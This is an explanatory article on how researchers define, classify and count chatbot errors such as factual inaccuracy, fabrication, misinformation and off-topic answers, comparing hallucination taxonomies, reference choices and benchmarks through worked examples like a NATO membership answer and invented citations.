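# Classifying and counting errors in chatbot answers: inaccuracy, fabrication, misinformation and off-topic drift

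## What counts as an error in a chatbot answer

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary written language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the word has mostly meant programs that run on a large language model, a system that learns the patterns of language from a very large collection of text. Chatbots misstate facts, invent sources and events, repeat popular falsehoods, and sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. Researchers sort and count these errors to compare chatbots and to judge how far people can rely on them. The counts depend heavily on how the researchers define an error.

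A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Developers train it on vast amounts of writing until it is good at estimating which token comes next, and then use human feedback to make its answers more useful and accurate. To answer a question, the model estimates how likely each token is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) note in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that the program does not always pick the most likely token, because a little randomness makes the writing more varied.

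Many chatbots can also search the web. The program turns the question into a search query and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. This gives the model more recent and specific material, but the model still writes its answer by predicting text. The answer can misstate what an accurate page says or repeat errors that were already on a page.

The prediction step does not check a sentence against the world. Likely sentences are often true because people write down many true things, but a plausible wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one. Testing habits seem to make this worse. *Output first*, by the philosopher Wyatt, quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2025 that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

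Pantsar and Fabry doubt that a false answer is a bug in the programmer's sense, because the hardware and code may be running exactly as intended when it is produced. They prefer the looser word "issue", arguing that a system built on general patterns will work most of the time but fail on content that fits those patterns badly. They divide chatbot mistakes into faulty language, false facts, and offensive or discriminatory content, and deal only with false facts. Their division has no separate category for answers that are grammatical, true and polite but irrelevant, which most users would surely count as failures.

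### One question, four faulty answers

The correct answer to the question "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" is no. The wall is only several metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so the naked eye can't see the wall from there. The table gives hypothetical chatbot answers to this question, each with a different kind of error.

| Faulty answer | What is wrong with it | Kind of error |
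|---|---|---|
| "No. The wall is only 900 kilometres long, and far too narrow to see." | The wall is real, but its length runs to many thousands of kilometres. | Factual inaccuracy |
| "No. The 1983 Lunar Landmark Survey found no trace of the wall." | There was no such survey. | Fabrication |
| "Yes. It is the only human-made structure visible from the Moon." | This is a popular myth, repeated as true. | Misinformation |
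| "Ming builders fired their bricks in kilns near the wall...", and so on for six paragraphs | Every sentence may be true, but the user still does not know about the Moon. | Off-topic drift |

The answer with the wrong length and the one with the invented survey both get the main point right, so someone who marked only the yes or no would pass them. Many researchers therefore break an answer (the whole text that a chatbot returns to one question or turn) into claims. A claim is one statement that a person can check on its own. "The wall is only 900 kilometres long, and far too narrow to see" contains two claims, one false and one true.

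The checker also needs a reference to compare the answer with: established fact, a document the user supplied, or the user's request itself. The brickmaking essay could agree with an encyclopedia and still not answer the question.

The kinds overlap. The Moon myth is factually wrong, like the 900-kilometre figure, but it is also misinformation because people were already spreading it before any chatbot repeated it. Some studies use "misinformation" more broadly, for any false content.

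Some poor answers contain no false claim. Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot replies that astronauts have photographed it from space. That is true, but they photographed it from low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, so the user will come away with the wrong idea. This is an omission, which is missing information that leaves an answer incomplete or misleading. An abstention is a refusal to answer or an admission of not knowing. It is hard to call "I don't know" false, but a chatbot that abstained on every question would make no factual errors and be useless, so evaluators have to decide how heavily to penalize abstentions.

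### From dialogue systems to "hallucination"

Early chatbots stated few facts that could be wrong. ELIZA, a program from 1966, looked for keywords in what the user typed and gave an empty remark if it found none. Most of the errors such programs made were replies that missed the question or lost track of the conversation. Researchers such as Ryuichiro Higashinaka and colleagues listed mainly errors of this kind when they catalogued the errors of dialogue systems before large language models.

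The word "hallucination" was used in computer vision before it was applied to chatbots, and its early meaning was fairly positive. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace an early use to 2000, when it meant adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image to make it more useful. Later work on images used the word for an error in which software detected objects that were not there.

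By 2017, language researchers had similarly noticed that machine translation systems could produce fluent sentences with no connection to the original. Maleki and colleagues count this as an early description of hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the original notion to a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, in which changes to an input sentence could make the translation unrelated to it.

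Summarization researchers then took up the idea, and from 2020 they counted any part of a summary that the source document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. By this rule, a chatbot would have hallucinated if it summarized an article on the Great Wall and added the correct distance to the Moon, which the article never mentioned. It soon became standard to distinguish "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which can't be verified from the source.

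Most people who ask ChatGPT a question supply no source document. Maleki and colleagues found very few definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release. Medicine and other fields then adopted the term, and its everyday meaning moved from "unsupported by the source" towards "false".

*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023), one of the first attempts to collect ChatGPT's errors, shows the newer usage. It groups examples, mainly from Twitter, under eleven headings, including reasoning, logic, arithmetic, factual errors, bias, humour, coding and grammar. Borji notes that people often call a chatbot's factual errors hallucinations. Some entries are plain mistakes. ChatGPT denied that 103 is a prime number, saying that both 3 and 101 divide it. In another exchange it called Jupiter less dense than Saturn, then gave densities of 1.33 and 0.69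 grams per cubic centimetre, which show the opposite. Borji files the Jupiter example under logic, though it would fit equally well under factual errors.

Other entries are less clearly errors. A user asked for an essay about a new type of blue wolf that scientists had supposedly discovered, and ChatGPT wrote one that included the animal's weight. The archive lists this as a hallucination, but the wolf came from the user, who might have wanted fiction. In another entry, a riddle asked how many of five birds remained on a branch after one was shot, and ChatGPT answered four. Borji's answer is none, presumably because the rest would fly away, but four is correct if the question was meant as simple subtraction.

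Borji describes the categories as arbitrary and allows that one failure can belong to several. The archive also became outdated quickly, since ChatGPT's version of 30 January 2023 already solved a puzzle about a trophy and a suitcase that an earlier version had failed. Because people post the failures they find funny or alarming, a collection like this can show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is.

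### The dispute over names

Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work from January 2013 to October 2023 to find out what researchers meant by "AI hallucination". The search returned 3,753 records, of which 333 gave a definition. That figure somewhat overstates the variety, since it includes papers that took their definition from an earlier one. Even so, the review found no consistent meaning. Within translation research alone, one definition included the phrase "fluent but irrelevant" and another "fluent but inadequate". Across fields, the descriptions ranged from departures from established knowledge to plain nonsense.

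Much of the argument is about whether to use the word "hallucination" at all. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception with no external cause. Applied to a chatbot, the word suggests that the system normally sees the world correctly but has this time seen something that isn't there. Østergaard and Nielbo, whose objections from psychiatry Maleki and colleagues relay, argued that a language model has no senses and that its errors come from data and prompts. They also called the metaphor stigmatizing because it links software errors to mental illness, particularly schizophrenia.

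Pantsar and Fabry reject the hallucination metaphor altogether. They say a metaphor helps only when the familiar thing is clear in itself and resembles the unfamiliar thing closely enough, and when their parts can be matched in some workable way. They argue that hallucination meets none of these conditions. Specialists disagree about what hallucinations are. Only a conscious perceiver can have one, and they see no evidence that any chatbot is one. A hallucination also involves perception, whereas a chatbot produces language, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action.

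Defenders of the word "hallucination" can answer that these errors affect the reader much as a hallucination would. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) argues that the text is fluent and seems to rest on something real, so people find it hard to catch, much as they find it hard to tell a hallucination from an ordinary perception. That is a fair explanation of why a reader would believe in the Lunar Landmark Survey, but it doesn't explain how the survey got into the answer. Others keep the word because it is familiar. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) keeps it as an umbrella term, while citing a study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

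"Confabulation" is the main alternative term from medicine. People who confabulate fill gaps in memory with false memories and usually believe them. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* lists dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, as conditions in which this typically occurs. The term therefore implies that a chatbot fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible content, without meaning to deceive. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that a more precise metaphor helps researchers and the public better understand the technology.

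Pantsar and Fabry object that someone who confabulates a memory has a personal past to misremember, and a chatbot has none. Supporters of the term can reply that they are comparing functions. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* calls the flaws of language models "functionally analogous" to human ones, while placing human confabulation in a conscious system. That reply seems enough to defend the comparison, but it doesn't address stigma, since "confabulation" is also a clinical term.

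Researchers have proposed technical definitions that might avoid these problems, but the definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next, with identical instructions. The definition deliberately leaves out errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulation" for consistent errors, and calls those that change with the wording of the prompt "semantic illusion". Rewording a prompt is a different test from changing a seed, but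 the two papers still give "confabulation" nearly opposite meanings.

The case for calling chatbot answers "bullshit" rests on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care what is true. In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow applied the idea to ChatGPT, and they later explained it to general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that a chatbot cannot care about truth because it cannot care about anything. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which does not, and they are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. On this view, correct answers are bullshit too, because the same process produced them with no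 concern for truth.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that calling chatbot output bullshit misdescribes the technology. A compass responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda, which a program lacks. The Glasgow philosophers answer that soft bullshit requires no intentions, only text that looks like a set of assertions and comes from something with no concern for whether they are true.

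Wyatt tries to keep the word "bullshit" without its psychological element. Building on an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan, he judges the output and ignores the process behind it. On his definition, an assertion is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. A list of five philosophy articles that do not exist would qualify, but a useful critique of a draft paper would not. This is a clear improvement for telling good answers from bad ones. It is less help in distinguishing kinds of bad answer, because Wyatt's signs of bullshit include inaccuracy, complete fabrication and irrelevance, which cover most of the table above.

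Pantsar and Fabry prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect" to mental metaphors, and question what the metaphors add. They answer the objection that this is only a matter of language by arguing that some users may take the metaphors literally and start treating a chatbot as a person, for example when seeking advice on something emotionally sensitive. They also reject the suggestion that the metaphors' everyday meanings are good enough, because people differ in what they mean by such words. Their argument is strong against using a metaphor as an explanation. Their proposal is weaker as a way of labelling errors, because "factually incorrect" fits the wrong length, the invented survey and the Moon myth equally well, and does not fit the brickmaking essay.

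The names also require different evidence. An annotator, someone who assigns error labels to answers, can search for the Lunar Landmark Survey and fail to find it, which is reasonable evidence for "fabrication". To call the same sentence a confabulation in the random-seed sense, the annotator would have to ask the chatbot the question repeatedly and see whether the survey still appeared. Calling it bullshit in Frankfurt's sense depends on a view about what the program can care about, which the annotator can't get from checking the answer.

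## Choosing what to check the answer against

In 2025 the Canadian public broadcaster CBC asked Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, what NATO does. Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing NATO to 32 members. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published after 22 public broadcasters tested four chatbots on questions about the news.

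Two checkers can do their job properly and still disagree about Copilot's claim about Sweden, because it matches the cited story but not NATO's membership on the day of the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" for agreement with the material or instructions that a chatbot received, which this claim had, and "factuality" for agreement with established fact, which it lacked.

The toolkit's definition of accuracy covers both references. It lists the NATO answer under out-of-date information, along with a May 2025 answer in which ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope. Francis had died, and the source ChatGPT cited already gave Leo XIV as pope, so the claim was unfaithful to its source as well as false. Anyone trying to fix the chatbots needs to know the difference, because Copilot lacked a newer article, while ChatGPT had the right one and misreported it.

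### A document as the reference

The obvious reference for checking a summary is the document it summarizes. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used 500 BBC news articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by computer systems and one by a BBC journalist. Three annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support, ignoring at this stage whether the words were true. They called a marked passage intrinsic if it misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain.

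One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system's summary mentioned "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but it does not say that he had held the office, so this is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system added that the election was in 2016. The year is correct, but the article does not give it, so this is an extrinsic hallucination.

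By this test, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the summaries by journalists. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles, and often included true information that the rest of the article did not repeat. The 77% rate is therefore almost useless for judging whether the journalists told the truth.

In a second round, the annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true. The best system's summaries were faithful for 26.9% of the articles and unfaithful but true for another 7.8%, so checking against outside sources as well as the article raised its pass rate to 34.7%. The effect was modest because more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure comes from systems that predate ChatGPT, and the study counted a summary as true only if all three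 annotators agreed. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improved a summary, though they found no consensus among researchers about this.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but applied the test that became standard, in which intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones can't be verified from it. If an article says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has started clinical trials, which the article never mentions, the hallucination is extrinsic.

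The change in definition moves some cases from one category to the other. The Goldsmith article did not say whether Khan had ever been mayor, so "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" does not contradict it. The phrase is intrinsic under the 2020 definition, because its parts came from the article, but extrinsic under the later one.

The survey also allows the source to vary with the task. The source for a summary is the document being summarized, while the source for a conversation can be the earlier turns or background text supplied with them. Research on question answering often treats world knowledge as the source. Copilot was answering a question, but it was also relaying an article. Its claim about Sweden contains no hallucination if the source is the article, but it contains an intrinsic hallucination if the source is world knowledge.

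### Adding the world as a reference

Because chatbots often answer without a source document, later schemes added a separate category for errors about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination either conflicts with real-world facts, which the survey classes as contradiction, or cannot be verified against them, which it classes as fabrication. Crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, for example, is a contradiction. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user asked for or supplied, or from the rest of the answer.

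That second definition contains three different references, and the survey gives an example of each:

- **The instruction.** A user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?", and the chatbot replies that the capital is Paris.
- **The supplied context.** A document says that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary says that it rises in the region's mountain ranges.
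- **The answer itself.** A chatbot solving an equation correctly reaches 2*x* = 8, then concludes that *x* = 3.

The Paris reply is true, so a checker with only an encyclopedia would pass it. Copilot's claim about Sweden, by contrast, matches the supplied context but conflicts with real-world facts, which makes it a factuality hallucination. The survey allows for this kind of case, since it discusses answers that were once correct but are now outdated.

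In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations into three categories, which first circulated in 2023. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user provided, as when a user's text is about a friend called Hill and the summary calls the friend Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the chatbot wrote earlier. In the survey's example, an answer about the NBA commissioner starts with Adam Silver, the current commissioner, and drifts into discussing Stern, a former one. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts world knowledge, as when a chatbot names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal.

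*Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that Huang and colleagues merged the input-conflicting and context-conflicting types, added logical inconsistency, and called the result faithfulness hallucination. The word "context" can mislead readers who compare the two schemes, because Huang and colleagues use it for material supplied to the chatbot, such as the document about the Nile, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the chatbot's own earlier words.

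The three-part scheme has a gap when a chatbot searches the web. Zhang and colleagues define the input as something the user provides, but Copilot found the NATO story itself. If Copilot had misreported the story, Huang and colleagues would call the error a context inconsistency, and their Nile example uses a retrieved document. Zhang and colleagues have no obvious category for such an error unless an evaluator stretches "input" to include pages the user never saw.

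The schemes also need a rule for claims that nobody can check. Zhang and colleagues treat all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, to have a clear standard. They acknowledge that other researchers would exempt some of it, such as an idea for a research paper, and that such content is not always harmful. The rule is easy to apply, but it counts any new idea a chatbot offers on request as a hallucination. Even checkable claims can be difficult, because there is no single authoritative source for world knowledge. NATO publishes a list of its members, but many questions have no equivalent reference.

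### Training data as the reference

Huang and Zhang both count a false claim about the world as a hallucination in their schemes. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that this confuses two problems. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input, and treat factuality as a separate problem that requires a reference outside the model.

They keep the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine both. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, in a case where the input neither supports nor refutes it. Their examples are mostly about the Olympics:

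- A model whose training data ended in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the Paris games of 2024 this is false, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination.
- A user supplies a document which says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. This is true, and it is an intrinsic hallucination.
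- A user asks about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong that does not exist. The model praises its collection of novels, which is an extrinsic hallucination.

The best argument for this separation is that the two problems need different remedies. Having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low reduces fabrications but doesn't give it any new information. Outdated facts can be corrected by giving the model newer documents. Copilot's claim about Sweden is an example of the second problem. The article supported the claim, so Bang and colleagues would call it a factuality failure and not a hallucination, and a newer article would probably have prevented it.

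Oddly, this separation means that a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon appears in plenty of ordinary writing, so a chatbot that repeated it would be wrong without hallucinating. Bang and colleagues accept this, and class TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, as mainly a test of factuality.

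A larger difficulty is that an outside evaluator usually can't search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Their benchmark has three new tasks. PreciseWikiQA generates 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia pages. LongWiki requires answers of at least a paragraph, splits them into claims, and checks each claim against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal uses questions about invented things, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, so any description the model gives is a hallucination. The benchmark generates new questions for each evaluation because a fixed set could leak into the training data of later models.

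The results for 13 models, most of them from 2024, show why it helps to count refusals separately. On PreciseWikiQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and hallucinated on 45% of those it answered. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model refused 57% and hallucinated on 27% of the rest. Llama hallucinated less often when it answered, but it answered only 32% of all the questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. When asked about invented things, GPT-4o treated them as real 42% of the time and Llama 7%.

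It is less clear that PreciseWikiQA measures something other than factuality. A judge model, a language model that assigns labels in place of a person, compares each answer with one drawn from a Wikipedia page, as in any test of facts. A wrong answer is evidence of hallucination only on the assumption that the model being tested was trained on that page. The pages also come from a 2023 collection, so a model could be marked wrong for giving a newer fact. Asking about invented things is a cleaner test, because a model can't have learned anything about an animal that doesn't exist.

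Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types, as Huang and colleagues do. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the HalluLens separation and its three tasks. Copilot's claim about Sweden would count towards a hallucination rate under the first paper's definition but not under the second's.

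### What "extrinsic" means

The year in the Goldsmith summary is true but unsupported by the article, and whether it counts as "extrinsic" depends on the definition used. Maynez and colleagues call "2016" an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not contain it. Before introducing their own categories, Huang and colleagues describe the older usage, in which output is extrinsic if neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify it. By that definition "2016" is not extrinsic, because any encyclopedia confirms the year of the election. For Bang and colleagues, it would be extrinsic only if it were inconsistent with the model's training data.

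*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls output "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Copilot's claim about Sweden is extrinsic by this definition because it conflicts with reality, but not by Maynez and colleagues' definition, because the cited article supports it.

"Factual hallucination" has the same problem. Maynez and colleagues use it for text that is true but missing from the document. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also applies it to a true statement that no example in the training data supports, on the grounds that the model had no basis for it. Huang and colleagues use the similar term "factuality hallucination" for claims that are false or unverifiable. A reader should find out what the answers were checked against before comparing a rate of extrinsic or factual hallucination with any other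 rate.

### A definition with a variable reference

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first posted in December 2025, tries to fit the competing schemes into one definition by leaving the reference for the evaluator to fill in. The evaluator has to specify three things:

- **The reference world model, *W*,** is whatever determines what is true for the task. It can be a document, a database, a web page or the position on a chessboard.
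- **The view function, *V*,** selects the part of *W* that the system should have access to for a given input.
- **The conflict policy, *P*,** says which source takes priority when sources disagree.

*W* consists of a set *S* of possible states of the world, a set *H* of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier turns, and a set *R* of rules for which states and histories can go together. Given the user's input *x* and the system's answer *y*, the evaluator breaks *y* into a set of claims, *C*(*y*). A truth function, *T*, uses *W* and *P* to label each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) is false for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*).

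In the NATO case, *x* is the question "What does NATO do?", *y* is Copilot's reply, and the claim *c* is that Sweden has not yet joined. An evaluator interested in faithfulness could let *W* be the CBC story from 2023. *V* would give Copilot the whole story, and under *P* nothing outside the story could override it. *T*(*x*, *c*) is then true, so the claim is not a hallucination.

An evaluator interested in current facts could let *W* consist of the story and NATO's membership list as of the day of the answer. Suppose Copilot's search found only the story, so *V* contains the story but not the list. Under *P*, the list overrides the story. *T*(*x*, *c*) is now false, and one false claim is enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination.

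In this case *V* does not change the verdict. The paper has a similar example in which a model with no documents names the wrong winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. *V* is empty, and the answer is still a hallucination. *V* is more useful for finding the cause of an error. Better searching changes *V*, so it could have helped Copilot, whose *V* lacked Sweden's accession. In the pope example, ChatGPT's *V* already contained the right name.

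The choice of claims also affects the result. If Copilot had written that, according to a 2023 report, Sweden was still outside NATO, the claim would have been true in both settings. The paper advises evaluators to keep such qualifications when they split an answer into claims.

The table applies each scheme to the claim that Copilot actually made.

| Scheme | What the claim is checked against | Label for "Sweden has not yet joined NATO" |
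|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | The cited story | No hallucination |
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | A source that depends on the task | None if the source is the story; intrinsic if it is world knowledge |
| Huang and colleagues | The request, the story and the rest of the answer for faithfulness; the world for factuality | Factuality hallucination |
| Zhang and colleagues | The user's input, the chatbot's earlier words and world knowledge | Fact-conflicting hallucination |
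| Bang and colleagues | The input and training data for hallucination; the world for factuality | Factuality failure, but no hallucination |
| Cossio | For "extrinsic", the training data or reality | Extrinsic hallucination |
| *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* | Whatever the evaluator puts in *W*, with conflicts resolved by *P* | None if *W* is the story; a hallucination if *W* includes the current list and the list has priority |

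### Disputed cases

The unified definition would be more useful if it could tell evaluators which *W* and *P* to choose. The choice matters in the paper's opening example, where a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher might call it true.

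In the paper's notation, the first researcher uses the supplied sentence as *W* and the second uses the real world. This explains why they disagree but doesn't settle who is right. The same is true of the HalluLens example of the Olympics on Mars. To choose between the references, an evaluator has to consider what the user wanted. Someone who asks where Holmes lives almost certainly wants the answer "Baker Street", and someone who asks what a document says wants its contents, even if they are wrong.

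The paper also offers a setting for chatbots that retrieve documents, which makes the NATO case harder for its definition. The setting treats retrieved documents as factually correct and gives them priority over the model's memory. In the paper's example, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, after retrieving a page that says the country has no real capital. The setting works for this example, but applied unchanged to Copilot, it treats the 2023 story as correct and so doesn't count the false claim about Sweden as an error.

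An evaluator could prevent this by adding a later source to *W* and letting newer sources override older ones. The notation allows such a rule, but the evaluator has to notice that it is needed. The paper leaves reference worlds that change over time to future work. It recommends a reference with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and acknowledges that the test then measures consistency with the snapshot rather than absolute truth. The date of the snapshot has to be fairly exact. For example, NATO had 30 members in March 2023 and 31 a month later, after Finland joined.

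The definition of hallucination does settle some disputes. The paper counts only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones. When the model adds that Freedonia has two million people, the paper labels the claim unknown because the retrieved material doesn't give a population. Zhang and colleagues would call the same claim a hallucination because they include all unverifiable claims.

The rule also creates a problem for the paper's claim to subsume the earlier definitions. If *W* is the Goldsmith article, the natural label for "2016" is unknown, so the year is not a hallucination. Yet unsupported additions of this kind made up most of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues counted. An evaluator can recover their result by treating the article as complete, as the paper's own summarization example does, so that anything missing from it is false. But the evaluator must then call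 a true date false, which seems a serious drawback for a unified definition.

Whether an ignored instruction counts as a hallucination also depends on the definition. Huang and colleagues count the reply "Paris" as a faithfulness hallucination when the user asked for a translation. Under the unified definition, it is not a hallucination because it makes no false claim. The paper that presents the unified definition also treats failure to follow instructions as a separate kind of error in agents, which are systems that take actions such as clicking buttons. An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" has hallucinated a button, but one that sees the page correctly and ignores the user's goal has not hallucinated. By the same reasoning, the essay on Ming brickmaking from the Great Wall example would contain no hallucination if all its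 facts were right.

According to the paper, conflict policies can be subjective when sources disagree, but evaluators already make these choices without stating them. The NATO case supports this. Two teams could label Copilot's answer differently, publish different error rates, and never discover that one had checked the cited story and the other the current membership. Writing down *W* and *P* would reveal the reason, though the teams would still have to argue about which choice suits a news question. The argument for current membership is strong because a person who asks what NATO does is asking about the alliance as it is now.

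The definition works best where nobody can dispute the reference. The paper proposes tests based on artificial worlds such as chess. A program that tracks the position of every piece can label the claim "White can capture Black's queen in one move" as false when a pawn is in the way, so no annotator is needed. For news, someone has to choose the sources, decide which has priority, and keep the reference up to date.

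## Telling a wrong fact from an invented one

A claim about the world can fail against an evaluator's chosen reference in two main ways. It can misdescribe something real, or it can describe something that doesn't exist. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. One answer lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language models, but TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. Another says tropical seas look turquoise because sunlight is refracted by the "Sapphire Lattice", a nonexistent underwater crystal network.

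As a working test, a claim counts as a factual inaccuracy if reliable evidence contradicts it, and as a fabrication if the thing it describes doesn't exist or has left no trace. One good textbook is enough to refute the claim that TF-IDF is a language model. To show that something doesn't exist, an evaluator has to search and find nothing, but that can also happen because the evaluator looked in the wrong place.

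*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, used a cautious rule. An academic search engine returned no matching title for 239 of 904 references that seemed to cite publications in the field. The researchers treated these only as possible inventions. They called a reference hallucinated if repeated manual searches also failed and it contained details they could show to be false. A rule like this probably misses some inventions, but it protects authors who cited something obscure.

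Failing to find something is much better evidence that it was invented when a complete record exists. If a reference gives a journal, volume and page numbers, the evaluator can open that volume and see whether the article is there. There is no complete record of everything a politician has said or every small meeting that has taken place.

### Partly real claims

A claim can be partly invented. This happens with references, because each part of a reference can be true or false separately. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false citations from 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, had found the citations and judged that chatbots had probably invented them. Ansari labelled 66 as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. The other seven included citations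 whose links led to unrelated papers.

Two of the 27 mixtures get different labels under the working test. One gives the title of a real paper, MuSR, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone else and names the wrong conference. A reader can still find the paper, so this is a factual inaccuracy. The other names nine researchers who did publish together in 2020, but gives a false title, volume and page numbers. It is better described as a fabrication with real authors, though it is arguably a garbled reference to their actual paper. A sensible rule is to ask whether enough correct detail remains to identify the work.

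Even "total fabrication" is a matter of degree. Ansari defines it as having no overlap with any real scholarly work, but the examples name real journals and conferences. Researchers also disagree about smaller errors. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a missing author as hallucination, while *Testing Our Foundations* does so only if the reference also contains false details. These definitions would give different hallucination rates for a bibliography with missing authors.

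Quotations raise a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot quotes Neil Armstrong as saying "one giant leap for humanity" when he stepped onto the Moon. In the recording he says "mankind", so the chatbot has misquoted a real remark. If it quotes a speech that Armstrong never gave, the speech is a fabrication. It helps to separate the claim that someone spoke from the claim about the words they used. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, by Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), annotators did something similar with Arabic chatbot answers, marking two errors if an answer gave a wrong Qur'anic reference and an invented quotation.

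Some claims are unsupported but may be true. In an example from the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model correctly names Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference answer doesn't mention the date, but according to the survey, it may be accurate. Austen finished an early version, called *First Impressions*, that year.

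This is a good reason to distinguish "no basis found" from "does not exist". "No basis found" is the result of a particular search, and a better search can overturn it.

### How detailed schemes draw the line

Xu and colleagues built a list of eleven error types, of which four concern facts about the world:

- **A factual recall error** gets a single fact wrong, such as naming Barcelona as Lionel Messi's current club.
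- **A factual inference error** gets a relation among several facts wrong. In their example, an answer about the colours in older cartoons describes artists colouring the images by computer.
- **A fabricated entity** is a person, object or concept that does not exist, such as the Sapphire Lattice.
- **A fictional attribution** makes something up about a real person or thing. For instance, an answer correctly links Mr Jones in *Animal Farm* to Tsar Nicholas II, then adds that the tsar negotiated secretly with Britain to establish a new form of monarchy in Eastern Europe.

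The first two are contradictions and the last two are fabrications. The boundary is least clear for fictional attribution. Under the main definition, reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove such a claim, but the instructions for checking examples require that careful analysis can refute it. A claim about a plausible private conversation between two real people would satisfy the definition but not the instructions.

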